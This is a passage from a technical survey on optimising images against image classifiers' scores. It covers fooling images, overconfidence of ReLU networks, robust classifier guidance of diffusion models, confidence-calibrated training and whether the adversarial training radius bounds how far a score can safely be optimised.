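One can also change the search instead of the network. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) represented a picture as the sum of layers with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, each enlarged to full size. They ran ascent on all the layers together, with random shifts and added noise, to raise the picture's similarity to a description, as measured by ordinary CLIP networks. This produced recognisable scenes, such as an erupting volcano, while ascent on the pixels alone produced the usual noise-like patterns. Changing a coarse layer changes many neighbouring pixels together, so the search can raise the score through broad shapes more easily than through separate pixels.

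Feather and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind. When they penalised roughness during the search, people recognised more of an ordinary network's metamers, though still fewer than they recognised from an adversarially trained network. So when plain ascent produces noise-like samples, it has reached those images first, and the accepted set may still contain recognisable pictures.

A different way of estimating dimension reversed the trend. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, searched for accepted pictures only within random flat slices of pixel space. In three-dimensional space, a random line usually misses a given line but hits a given plane. Similarly, a set that slices with few dimensions can hit must itself have many dimensions. If the search starts to succeed in slices of k dimensions, the estimate is 3,072 − k. For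 an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and a probability of 50%, the estimate was above 3,000 for every class.

Networks that coped better with random noise and common image corruptions had higher dimensions by this measure. This is compatible with the later result, because resistance to corruptions is different from resistance to attacks, and the two methods start and stop their searches differently. Two researchers worked on both studies, and whether they found that more robust networks have smaller accepted sets depends on what "robust" and "smaller" mean.

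### Why people saw animals in altered noise

The poor samples from robust CIFAR-10 networks seem to conflict with the human experiments of Gaziv and colleagues. People in those experiments chose the target class 70% of the time when they saw images made by ascent from uniform noise on an l2-trained ImageNet network.

The distance travelled does not explain the difference. Gaziv's search budget of 30 amounts to about 20 levels per value, so much of the original noise remained. The CIFAR-10 samples were usually still unrecognisable after a squared distance of 600, which corresponds to about 113 levels per value.

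The norm used in training is a more likely cause. All 18 CIFAR-10 networks were ranked by l-infinity robustness, and Gaziv and colleagues found in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* that l-infinity networks steered people's perception much less well than l2 networks. This is the most direct evidence available, although the paper's examples comparing the norms start from photographs rather than noise. Mirza and colleagues also got much better FIDs from l2 networks than from l-infinity networks.

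The data may also matter, since ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 pictures and so more room for texture and detail. When Salvatore and colleagues sampled robust ImageNet networks, the lower-dimensional sets contained distinct textures, parts of objects and patches of consistent colour. These were also l-infinity networks, so larger pictures seem to help even without a change of norm, although the samples did not reliably show whole objects.

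Such partial pictures could count as failures for researchers looking for whole objects but as successes in a forced choice. Gaziv's noise-start pictures were often unconvincing for some classes. The choice of classes may also help, since all nine were animals, as were all the recognisable CIFAR-10 samples.

Gaziv's searches ran for a set number of steps and did not stop at 0.9. More optimisation may have developed the animal's features further, in which case stopping early would have made the pictures worse. Testing this would require running searches on both kinds of network from the same noise, continuing past 0.9, and showing the pictures to the same people.

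### Confidence along a ray

Hein and colleagues proved that high confidence far from the data is almost unavoidable for a large family of networks that use the ReLU function. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides pixel space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the picture plus a constant.

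Take a picture x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The point αx moves along a straight ray from the all-black picture. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it cannot enter it again. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good. From then on, each logit is

z_k = s_k α + a_k

where s_k is the slope for class k along this ray and a_k is a constant. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of the others by an ever larger margin, so its probability approaches 100%.

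For example, let the logits in the final region be 0.2α + 4 for "cat" and 0.5α + 1 for "ship". If the ray is already in that region at α = 1, "cat" leads by 2.7 and has a probability of about 94%. The two are equal at α = 10. "Ship" leads by 3 at α = 20 (about 95%) and by 9 at α = 40 (about 99.99%). The slopes alone decide which class wins at large α, so nothing in the picture has to look like a ship.

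The theorem holds for almost every starting image, provided no two classes have identical slopes throughout a region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition. Adversarial training changes the slopes and constants but leaves the network piecewise linear, so the theorem also applies to robust ReLU networks. The theorem does not cover networks with smooth activation functions.

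Some classifiers behave differently. A radial basis function network computes its logits from functions that peak at the training examples. Far from all the examples, these functions are close to zero, so all classes have nearly the same logit and probability.

### What bounded pixels change

A valid picture can be scaled along the ray only until its brightest value reaches 1. If that value starts at 0.5, scaling can at most double it. The theorem describes what happens as α grows without bound, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not guarantee high confidence for any valid picture.

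In practice, the limit gave their ordinary networks little protection. They multiplied uniform noise by increasing amounts until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. Networks trained for low confidence on noise also reached that confidence, though usually at a larger factor. Scaling pushes most of the noise values far above 1, but after the team clipped them back into the allowed range, the ordinary network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the pictures. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to exactly 1, so the picture is mostly white with scattered coloured specks.

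These networks had no adversarial training, but robust ones are also overconfident on unfamiliar pictures. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, tested whether confidence could separate CIFAR-10 pictures from pictures of other kinds. An ordinary network gave a random CIFAR-10 picture higher confidence than a random picture of another kind 94.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for a network adversarially trained at an l2 radius of 0.5.

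The robust network did better than the ordinary one once an attacker could change the unfamiliar pictures by up to 1 in l2 to raise the confidence. It then gave the CIFAR-10 picture the higher confidence 57.4% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary network. Guessing would give 50%, so a small search starting from an unfamiliar picture was enough to make the robust network's confidence almost useless for detecting such pictures.

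## Methods that keep the search near real images

A robust classifier can give a high score to images that people would reject, so a search for good images needs something to keep it close to real ones. One can limit the search, combine the score with a model of real images, represent the image differently, or retrain the classifier. Only retraining changes the classifier's score, while the other methods make the search less likely to reach images with misleadingly high scores.

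### Limits on the search

The simplest way to limit the search is to start from a realistic picture. Mirza and colleagues compared Gaussian seeds with random noise and found that the starting picture can matter a great deal, but a long enough run can still move the image away from the real data.

A distance limit restricts how far the search can move an image, but a good limit is hard to choose. Gaziv and colleagues' results imply that a cautious limit can stop the search just where the score differs most from people's judgements. An alternative is to subtract a penalty from the score that grows with distance, much as developers of language models penalise drift from the original model. The search then moves an image further when the score rises steeply.

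A smoothness penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Speckle has large differences everywhere, while a broad shape has them only at its edges, so the penalty favours shapes. But a smooth picture can still show the wrong thing. Blue sky is very smooth, and it seemed to raise the horse score of one of Santurkar and colleagues' classifiers.

### Stopping when a second classifier disagrees

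Another method is to stop the search when the score from a second model, the surrogate, starts to fall. Suppose the search uses a robust classifier, the guide, to turn a photograph of a sparrow into one of a goldfinch. Every 20 steps, the surrogate scores the picture for "goldfinch", but the search does not use its gradients. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Guide | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | People who see a goldfinch |
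|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 20 | 60% | 25% | 45% | 20% |
| 40 | 95% | 70% | 88% | 65% |
| 60 | 99% | 82% | 96% | 75% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 78% | 98% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.98% | 65% | 99% | 40% |

Suppose the search stops after two checks in a row below the surrogate's best score, and keeps the picture that had the best score. Surrogate A's score peaks at step 60 and is lower at steps 80 and 100, while the guide's own score gives no reason to stop at any point. The search therefore stops at step 100 and returns the picture from step 60, which is also the one that most people recognise.

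Surrogate B shares the guide's errors, so its score keeps rising and the rule never stops the search. This can easily happen if both networks learned from the same photographs, because they may then rely on the same misleading cues.

Exaggeration is a harder problem, because even two perfect classifiers would score an unrealistically yellow goldfinch higher than a real one. A surrogate classifier can reveal weaknesses specific to the classifier guiding the search, but only a judge of realism, such as a person, can notice that the bird is too yellow.

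Choosing one picture out of six optimises the surrogate's score only slightly. Choosing the best of thousands of runs would optimise it much more, so the final evaluation needs a measure that was not used to make the choice. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) includes such measures in its tests of text-to-image generation. Its method raised PickScore, a learned measure of human preference, to 0.266, compared with 0.244 for an earlier method. Of two measures that the search did not use, HPSv2 rose from 0.303 to 0.315 and an aesthetic score fell slightly, from about 5.7 to 5.62. The rise in HPSv2 is encouraging, but HPSv2 was also trained on people's choices between pictures, so it may share some of PickScore's errors.

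Zaher and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. They compared five ways of altering animal photographs to change a classifier's label, all of which searched over the inputs of an image generator. All five changed the label at least 92% of the time, so success rate hardly distinguished them. Their FID scores ranged from 8.3 to 23.5. On a version of FID based on a robust network, scores ranged from 9.1 to 50.1, and the worst belonged to a method whose ordinary FID was 18.5. The team's own method, which keeps changes small in the features of a robust network, scored best on both versions. The network used for scoring was a separate one, but a bias common to robust networks could still favour that method.

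### Classifier guidance of diffusion models

A diffusion model can keep correcting the picture while the classifier steers it. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the model takes the current picture xₜ, predicts the mean μ and covariance Σ of a slightly less noisy one, and draws the next picture from that distribution. Classifier guidance shifts the mean towards class y:

μ′ = μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y|xₜ)

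The guidance weight s sets how strongly the classifier influences the image. If Σ gives a pixel value a variance of 0.01 and the gradient for that value is 2, a weight of 1 shifts the value by 0.02. This shift is small compared with the random noise in the same step, which has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the diffusion model can correct an implausible change later.

Bayes' rule shows why adding a diffusion model works better than ascent on the classifier's probability alone. The gradient of the classifier's log probability, ∇ log p(y|x), equals ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x). The diffusion model adds ∇ log p(x), which at a weight of 1 cancels the subtracted term and leaves ∇ log p(x|y), the direction towards typical pictures of the class.

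In the earlier example with two bell curves centred on −1 and 1, ascent on the probability of class B never stopped. Guidance with weight s corresponds to sampling from a density proportional to p(x) × p(B|x)ˢ, which has a peak:

| Guidance weight | Most probable x | Approximate spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.45 | 0.51 |

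A larger weight makes the samples more exaggerated and more alike. For a real diffusion model, the table shows only the direction of the effect. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that weights other than 1 do not generally correspond to a valid density.

A classifier that guides a diffusion model has to classify images that are still full of noise. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* reports that a face classifier trained only on clean images fell to chance accuracy before a quarter of the noise schedule had been applied. One remedy is to classify the diffusion model's prediction of the finished image, which takes much more memory. Averaging the gradient over many steps stabilised the guidance further. The paper calls a classifier robust if it was trained on noisy images, which doesn't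 imply that it resists adversarial attacks.

### A robust guide

Kawar and colleagues trained a guide to withstand both noise and attacks. They added noise to 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet pictures, attacked them with up to seven steps of PGD within an l2 radius of 0.5, and trained the guide on the results. They stopped each attack as soon as the guide misclassified the picture, because full attacks on very noisy pictures can overwhelm a network early in training.

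An existing diffusion model that took the class label as an input had an FID of 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with an ordinary guide and 2.85 with the robust one. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a guide at all.

The team also measured quality by precision, the share of generated pictures that fall within the region of real ones, and variety by recall, the share of real pictures that fall within the region of generated ones.

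| Guidance weight | Ordinary guide: precision | Ordinary guide: recall | Robust guide: precision | Robust guide: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

At a weight of 0.5 the two guides are almost indistinguishable. At larger weights the robust guide is slightly better on both measures, but its pictures lose variety nearly as fast. Robustness seems to improve the trade-off only slightly.

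Raters preferred the robust guide's pictures in 40.4% of 5,018 answers and the ordinary guide's in 32.4%, and expressed no preference in the rest. They saw 200 pairs, each made from the same random noise and label, and said which picture was more realistic and better matched the description. This is useful evidence because raters in the forced-choice experiments weren't asked about realism. But a single question covered both realism and fit to the label. The team also ran each guide at the weight that gave it the best FID, 1 for the robust guide and 0.5 for the ordinary one, so some of the preference may come from the stronger guidance.

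The survey matters more because FID may share errors with the guiding classifier. Kawar and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that repeatedly following an ordinary classifier's gradients resembles an attack on Inception, the network used to compute FID, so FID could improve without the images looking better. They argue that this objection doesn't apply to robust gradients because people can see the class in them, but a result from Santurkar and colleagues leaves this uncertain. Their robust classifier beat BigGAN on the Inception Score while doing much worse on FID, so following robust gradients may also raise Inception's confidence by more than the image quality justifies.

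On CIFAR-10 the guides made little difference. The best FID was 7.67 without guidance, 7.62 with the ordinary guide and 7.58 with the robust one. The training radius mattered even less. At a fixed weight, l2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gave FIDs of 7.62, 7.60 and 7.63.

### When the guidance weight is too large

Most recent work uses classifier-free guidance, which replaces the classifier's gradient with the difference between the diffusion model's predictions with and without the label. By Bayes' rule, that difference also points towards a higher p(y|x), so giving it too large a weight has much the same effect as giving the classifier's gradient too large a weight.

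Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, attribute oversaturated colours and unrealistic artifacts to an excess of broad, slowly varying patterns that builds up over the sampling steps, and they give that excess less weight. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, adds that brightness can drift and that guidance for one attribute can disturb others. It recommends clipping extreme values, rescaling the guidance and keeping its weight moderate late in the run. These repairs change only the sampling. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still cites the problem as the reason for developing other forms of guidance.

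A classifier's confidence doesn't show whether the images have become less varied. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) measures success by the probability Inception assigns to the intended class, at guidance weights from 0.01 to 10, and acknowledges that large weights may make images less diverse.

Strong guidance can also push samples away from the training data, where a learned score is unreliable. In *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025), uncorrected guidance produced molecules with inflated predicted scores, and many were unrealistic by separate measures of drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Even when samples still resemble the data, guidance can produce ones that a classifier mislabels. *NatADiff* (2025) does this deliberately, and stronger guidance made its attack succeed more often. A diffusion model therefore makes unrealistic pictures less likely but does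 not correct the classifier's score.

### Guides that become certain too early

Guidance can also fade out too early. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025) reports that classifiers often become nearly certain while the picture is still half-formed. The gradient of the log-probability contains the factor 1 − p_y, so it almost vanishes, and the remaining steps get hardly any guidance.

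One proposed method subtracts a penalty from the classifier's score, equal to α times the divergence of the classifier's probabilities from a much less certain target. The target spreads 90% of the probability evenly over all classes and adds the other 10% to the chosen one. In the simplest case, where the other classes share the remaining probability equally, an α of 0.1 makes the combined score peak when the chosen class has a probability of about 92% and fall as confidence rises further.

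The best version reached an FID of 2.13 on 128 by 128 ImageNet pictures, better than Kawar and colleagues' 2.85, although the set-ups differ. It also needed no adversarially trained guide. The penalty changes what the search maximises but doesn't change the classifier. Javid and colleagues also changed the score itself by fine-tuning a classifier so that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but this improved FID by only about 3%.

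Adversarial training helped in a related task. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* trains a classifier to distinguish a generator's unfinished images from those on a path that leads to real data, then follows the classifier's gradient to correct the unfinished images. On CIFAR-10, this lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and extra corrections did not help consistently. A model trained to estimate the direction towards more probable images achieved a slightly better FID of 3.37.

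### Natural-looking pictures from non-robust networks

Direct Ascent Synthesis, the method with which Fort and Whitaker got recognisable scenes from ordinary CLIP networks, needs neither adversarial training nor a generator. It runs ascent on layers of different resolutions, which add up to the picture:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) )

Pᵣ is the layer of r by r pixels, and "resize" enlarges it to 224 by 224. The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

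The layers make broad changes grow much faster than speckle. If enlargement simply repeats pixels, one value in the 4 by 4 layer controls a block of 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 in all), and its gradient is the sum of theirs. That sum is 3,136 times as large as a single pixel's gradient when all the gradients agree, as in a broad change, but only about 56 times as large when their signs are random, as in speckle.

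Each of the 100 steps averaged gradients over three CLIP networks and 32 copies of the picture, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise. In one example, adding the altered copies and extra networks to plain ascent on pixels produced some structure, and then adding the layers produced a coherent picture. A single CLIP network was enough, though some worked particularly badly for no obvious reason. The finished pictures had roughly the same balance of broad and fine detail as photographs.

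These methods don't make CLIP's score more trustworthy. The same networks give high scores to noise-like patterns when the search works directly on pixels, and small adversarial changes to an image still fool them. A plausible picture therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is robust, because the plausibility may come from the way the search represents pictures.

The search could also raise the score by adding visible flaws to the picture. CLIP tends to give higher scores to pictures that contain the words of the description, so Fort and Whitaker subtracted a multiple of the picture's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to discourage writing. They used "multiple exposure" in the same way to prevent several images from being overlaid in one picture. The multi-resolution layers don't prevent these failures, because words and repeated objects can be large shapes. Quality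 also varied between runs and descriptions, and the evidence consists of example pictures without human ratings.

### Training for low confidence away from photographs

Retraining can make the score fall where it should. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suggest that ordinary adversarial training extends badly beyond its radius because it demands high confidence right up to the edge. Their method, CCAT, asks for less confidence as the perturbation δ grows:

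target = λ × correct label + (1 − λ) × equal probability for every class

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))¹⁰

With ten classes, the target probability for the correct class falls from 100% on the unaltered picture to 41% at a tenth of the training radius ε and about 10% at half of ε. The training attack searches for the perturbation that gives a wrong class the highest confidence. Half of each batch consists of unaltered pictures, so the network still learns to be confident on photographs.

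In use, the classifier rejects pictures when its confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold so that 99% of correctly classified, unaltered pictures pass. The table gives the error rate among accepted CIFAR-10 pictures, except in the last row. Both networks were trained at an l-infinity radius of 0.03, or about 8 levels out of 255.

| Test | Adversarial training | CCAT |
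|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| l-infinity 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| l-infinity 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| l2 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Attacked noise accepted | 75.0% | 0.0% |

CCAT did much better under l2 attacks but brought almost no benefit at twice the training radius, the most direct test of whether low confidence extends outwards. Results at larger radii vary by dataset, however. On MNIST, with a training radius of 0.3, CCAT's error rate at 0.4 was 11.9%, compared with 100% for adversarial training. On house numbers, its error rate at twice the training radius was 53.1%, compared with 88.4% for adversarial training.

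The last row does not show that the problem of ascent from noise is solved. The attack could change each value of the noise by only 0.03, so the result does not show where a long ascent would end.

Low confidence can also make bad pictures harder for the optimiser to find without removing them, because the gradient gives little direction where the probability is nearly flat. On house numbers at the training radius, the most successful of 84 attack runs gave CCAT an error rate of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each picture across all the runs gave 39.1%. For adversarial training, the two figures were much closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%. This suggests that CCAT stops some searches only because they get stuck, and a more persistent optimiser may still find high scores that are wrong.

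### Training on unfamiliar pictures

Augustin and colleagues also trained on pictures that belong to none of the classes. Their method, RATIO, minimises the sum of two worst-case losses:

E_in [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_in of L(x + δ, y) ] + λ E_out [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_out of L(x + δ, uniform) ]

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second trains the classifier to give all classes equal probability on unfamiliar images, even after an attack has altered those images to raise the classifier's confidence. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

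Adding unfamiliar pictures can stop a long ascent, much as a broad rival class did in the example with two bell curves. In that example, we can add a broad set of unfamiliar examples to the original two classes, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 4 and the same total weight as those two classes combined. If we ignore perturbations, the ideal probability of B then peaks at about 80% near x = 1.6 and falls to about 50% at x = 5. Ascent stops fairly near typical examples without a distance limit because the score itself has changed.

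For CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues took the unfamiliar training pictures from a collection of 80 million small images and used an l2 radius of 1 around them. The unfamiliar pictures in the tests came from other datasets. As before, the last two columns show how often the network is more confident on a CIFAR-10 picture than on an unfamiliar one, first without an attack and then with an attack of l2 size 1 on the unfamiliar picture.

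| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 0.5 | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, l2 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| RATIO, l2 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 95.6% | 83.6% |
| RATIO, l2 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |
| Joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues | 92.8% | 40.5% | 75.0% | 14.6% |

RATIO raised the figure under attack by more than 25 points without lowering accuracy. The extra pictures also made the networks more robust around photographs, perhaps because the networks learned from them to ignore misleading features. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figure under attack rose from 29.9% to only 55.5%.

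Grathwohl and colleagues said that their joint model does not confidently classify nonsensical images. Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this, and the last row suggests the opposite. Training on an estimated density evidently does not ensure low confidence on unfamiliar images.

The team then ran 500 steps of ascent from unfamiliar pictures, with l2 budgets from 0.5 to 3. With both kinds of network, the ascent added recognisable features of the chosen class. The adversarially trained network often became confident before strong features appeared, while RATIO's confidence generally rose as the features appeared. This is the best evidence here that retraining can make a score more trustworthy during a search, but it rests on example pictures, and the largest budget was only three times the radius used around unfamiliar pictures in training.

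The improvement also depends on which unfamiliar pictures the training includes. A collection of ordinary photographs contains few goldfinches that are too yellow or dogs with extra ears, so training with RATIO does little to lower the classifier's confidence on such pictures. On Restricted ImageNet, RATIO's altered pictures showed the right class but often looked artificial because parts of the animals did not line up.

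## Does the radius bound how far a score can safely be optimised?

Retraining can make a score more reliable, but the optimiser still needs a limit, and the training radius seems a natural one. If a classifier correctly labels every picture within a distance r of a photograph, an optimiser that moves the photograph by at most r cannot cause a wrong label.

Let f(x) be the classifier's label for picture x, and O(x) the label people would give it. Suppose both stay the same throughout the ball around a starting picture x₀:

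f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) = O(x₀) = O(x₀ + δ) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

The classifier and people then agree on every picture within reach, so none of them is a fooling image. The logic is sound, but it needs four premises:

1. The classifier is robust around this particular starting picture.
2. The norm that limits the optimiser is the one in which the classifier is robust.
3. The robustness withstands this optimiser as well as the attack used to test it.
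4. People would give every picture in the ball the same label.

### How well the premises hold

Robust accuracy is an average over starting pictures. The best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues withstands attack on 73.71% of test pictures. If a user starts searches from ten pictures chosen at random, the chance that the network withstands attack on all ten is 0.7371¹⁰, or about 5%. Keeping the result with the highest score then tends to select a search in which the network failed. Robust accuracy does not cover searches that start from a Gaussian seed or from noise, because training only perturbs photographs.

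The choice of norm can matter a great deal. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) analysed two classes that lie on concentric spheres. When the spheres have radii of 1 and 3 in 3,072 dimensions, the most robust boundary in l2 runs midway between them, 1 from each. The most robust boundary in l-infinity comes within an l2 distance of about 0.05 of the inner sphere. A classifier with the best possible l-infinity robustness can therefore fail after an l2 change about a twentieth as large as the best l2 classifier tolerates. This gap grows in proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions.

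Robustness to one attack doesn't guarantee robustness to another. An early attack on smoothed classifiers, which raised the average loss over noisy copies of a picture, had little effect. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) made a much stronger attack by averaging the probabilities before computing the loss. A certificate holds against every optimiser within the certified radius, but few pictures have a large one. Even after training against the stronger attack, only 17% of ImageNet test pictures had both a correct label and a certified l2 radius of 3.5, up from 9%.

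Photographs of different classes lie far apart, which suggests that people's labels should be constant within the usual radii. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that every CIFAR-10 test picture is at least 0.220 in l-infinity distance from any training picture of another class, seven times the usual radius of 8/255. They proved that if classes are this well separated, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust.

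But their measurement covers only pictures in the dataset, and people can label many pictures that no dataset contains. Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 attacked pictures that no longer fitted their original label, all within 8/255 of a test picture. Limiting the number of changed pixels doesn't reliably preserve the label either. Tramèr and colleagues changed what people saw in 55% of MNIST digits, and the successful changes altered an average of only about 26 of the 784 pixels.

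### What staying inside the ball costs

Suppose all four premises hold for a photograph of a sparrow, and the optimiser's task is to turn it into a goldfinch. Everyone sees a sparrow in every picture within the ball, and the classifier labels each one a sparrow. The optimiser therefore can't produce a picture there that people see as a goldfinch, or one that the classifier mislabels as a goldfinch. It can make a useful change of class only outside the ball, where the guarantee no longer applies. For the network that Gaziv and colleagues trained at an l2 radius of 10, people began to choose the target class at a distance of about 11.

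A user who only wants a clearer goldfinch could stay inside the ball, but the guarantee would not help much because it covers only the label, not the score. Even when all four premises hold, an optimiser could raise the probability of "goldfinch" through changes that people cannot see.

### Why balls do not chain

Moving a picture by r and then moving the result by r again may not be safe. The second move requires the classifier to be robust around the new picture, but training aims for robustness only around photographs.

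No useful classifier could be robust around every picture. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in l2, so it takes 44 steps of at most 3 to get from a photograph of a goldfinch to one of a pineapple. If the label stayed the same within 3 of every picture along the way, the classifier would label the pineapple a goldfinch. A classifier that tells them apart must change its label somewhere along the path, and its safe radius there is zero. An optimiser must cross such a point to change the label.

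The table compares distances for 224 by 224 pictures with a training radius of 3. The results at 9 and 30 are for Gaziv and colleagues' network.

| l2 distance | Multiple of the radius | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Training perturbations end |
| 9 | 3 | People begin to choose the target class |
| 19 | 6 | A pineapple can replace a goldfinch |
| 30 | 10 | People choose the target class about 60% of the time |
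| 130 | 43 | Typical distance between two photographs |

If two photographs are 130 units apart, the balls around them cover 6 units of the straight line between them, less than 5% of its length. Other photographs' balls are unlikely to fill the gap. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared the volume of the balls around the training examples with the volume of a tube of the same radius around the whole data manifold. They proved that, for a fixed number of examples, the balls' share of the tube approaches zero as the number of off-manifold dimensions grows.

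The effect appears even when the manifold is a straight line and the examples are spaced so that neighbouring balls just touch. The balls fill 79% of the tube in two dimensions and 67% in three, but only 2.3% in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.3% in the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 by 224 picture. If the manifold is instead a flat 20-dimensional surface, which is close to one estimate for a CIFAR-10 class, the balls fill at most about 10⁻²⁰ of the tube in CIFAR-10's pixel space. The balls cover the whole manifold in each of these cases, so every real picture lies in a ball, but in the two picture spaces almost none of the pictures near the manifold do.

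*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) notes that the attack used in training is confined to these balls, so it cannot find errors in the rest of the tube. The classifier's behaviour there depends on how it extrapolates. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest example, extends each label far out at right angles to the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell constructed a case with a k-dimensional manifold in which a method that guarantees only the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as a nearest-neighbour classifier to be equally robust, or at least 1,024 times as many for k = 20.

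Their argument concerns what training guarantees, and a network may do better than that. The CIFAR-10 network that MadryLab trained at a radius of 0.5 still classified 40% of pictures correctly under attack at a radius of 1, but the training radius alone would not have predicted that measurement.

### What would extend the bound

To cover longer distances, the argument needs a limit on how fast the score and the target can change. Let s(x) be the classifier's probability for the chosen class, and t(x) the share of people who see that class. Suppose that moving a picture by a distance d changes s by at most A × d and t by at most B × d. Mathematicians call A and B Lipschitz constants. If s and t differ by e at the start, then at distance r

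|s − t| ≤ e + A r + B r = e + (A + B) r

In the worst case, the score rises as fast as it can while the share of people who see the class falls as fast as it can. If, for illustration, e = 0.05 and A + B = 0.15, the bound is 0.5 at the training radius of 3 and 4.55 at a distance of 30. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is useless beyond a distance of about 6.3, roughly twice the training radius.

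However small its constants, the bound stops being informative by the time a picture has completely changed class. If a picture that nobody takes for a goldfinch becomes one that everybody does, t has changed by 1, so B × r is at least 1, and so is the bound.

B is also hard to measure. The change of l2 size 19 that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple shows that B is at least 1/19, or about 0.053. Such experiments give only a minimum for B, because a smaller change might have the same effect. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may miss some small changes that would alter what people see.

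A is easier to limit, at least for smoothed classifiers. Salman and colleagues derived the certified radius from a Lipschitz property of this kind. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) proves that √(2/(πσ²)) is a valid Lipschitz constant for noise of standard deviation σ, or about 1.6 at σ = 0.5. The limit on Φ⁻¹ of the score implies a constant half as large, about 0.8. Even with this smaller constant, e = 0.05 and B = 0, the bound reaches 1 at a distance of 1.2. Lowering A to 0.075, half of the total in the illustration, would require a σ of about 5.3. This is more than five times the full range of a pixel value, so the noise would hide the picture.

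A training radius does not give a value for A. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of two training examples from different classes and a classifier that switches abruptly halfway between them. Each label holds for almost half the distance, but the score jumps at the boundary, so no Lipschitz constant exists. Conversely, if every class's score has Lipschitz constant A and the top class leads by m, the label cannot change within a distance of m/(2A), because the leader's score can fall and a rival's can rise by at most A per unit of distance.

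Yang and colleagues estimated how steeply the outputs of trained networks change. They searched the l-infinity ball around each test picture for the largest ratio of total output change to distance, then averaged these ratios. On CIFAR-10, the average was about 426 for an ordinary network and 26 for an adversarially trained one, so robust training does make the outputs change more slowly. But two robust networks on Restricted ImageNet had averages of 288 and 2,145, although their robust accuracies were similar, at 82.3% and 79.9%. The estimates also cover only points within the training radius, while the bound depends on the steepest change anywhere the optimiser might go.

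The bound is also loose because it adds A and B even when the score and the target rise together. At a distance of 30, people chose Gaziv and colleagues' target class about 60% of the time. Even if the guiding network was certain of the target, the average gap was only about 0.4. A tighter bound would use a single constant C for how fast the difference s − t can change:

|s − t| ≤ e + C r

If the score is always 0.2 higher than the target, C is zero however fast both change. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) bounds the errors of language-model evaluators by distance in a similar way, and notes that a constant offset is harmless because it leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. But estimating C requires knowing what people see along the way, which we can't learn by measuring the classifier alone.

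### The radius as a rule of thumb

The evidence suggests that scores are neither usually reliable inside the training radius nor usually unreliable outside it, so the radius doesn't work even as an unproven rule of thumb.

For many pictures, even the best networks fail inside the radius. A network can also be wrong when it keeps its label, as Tramèr and colleagues found with digits altered enough that people labelled them differently.

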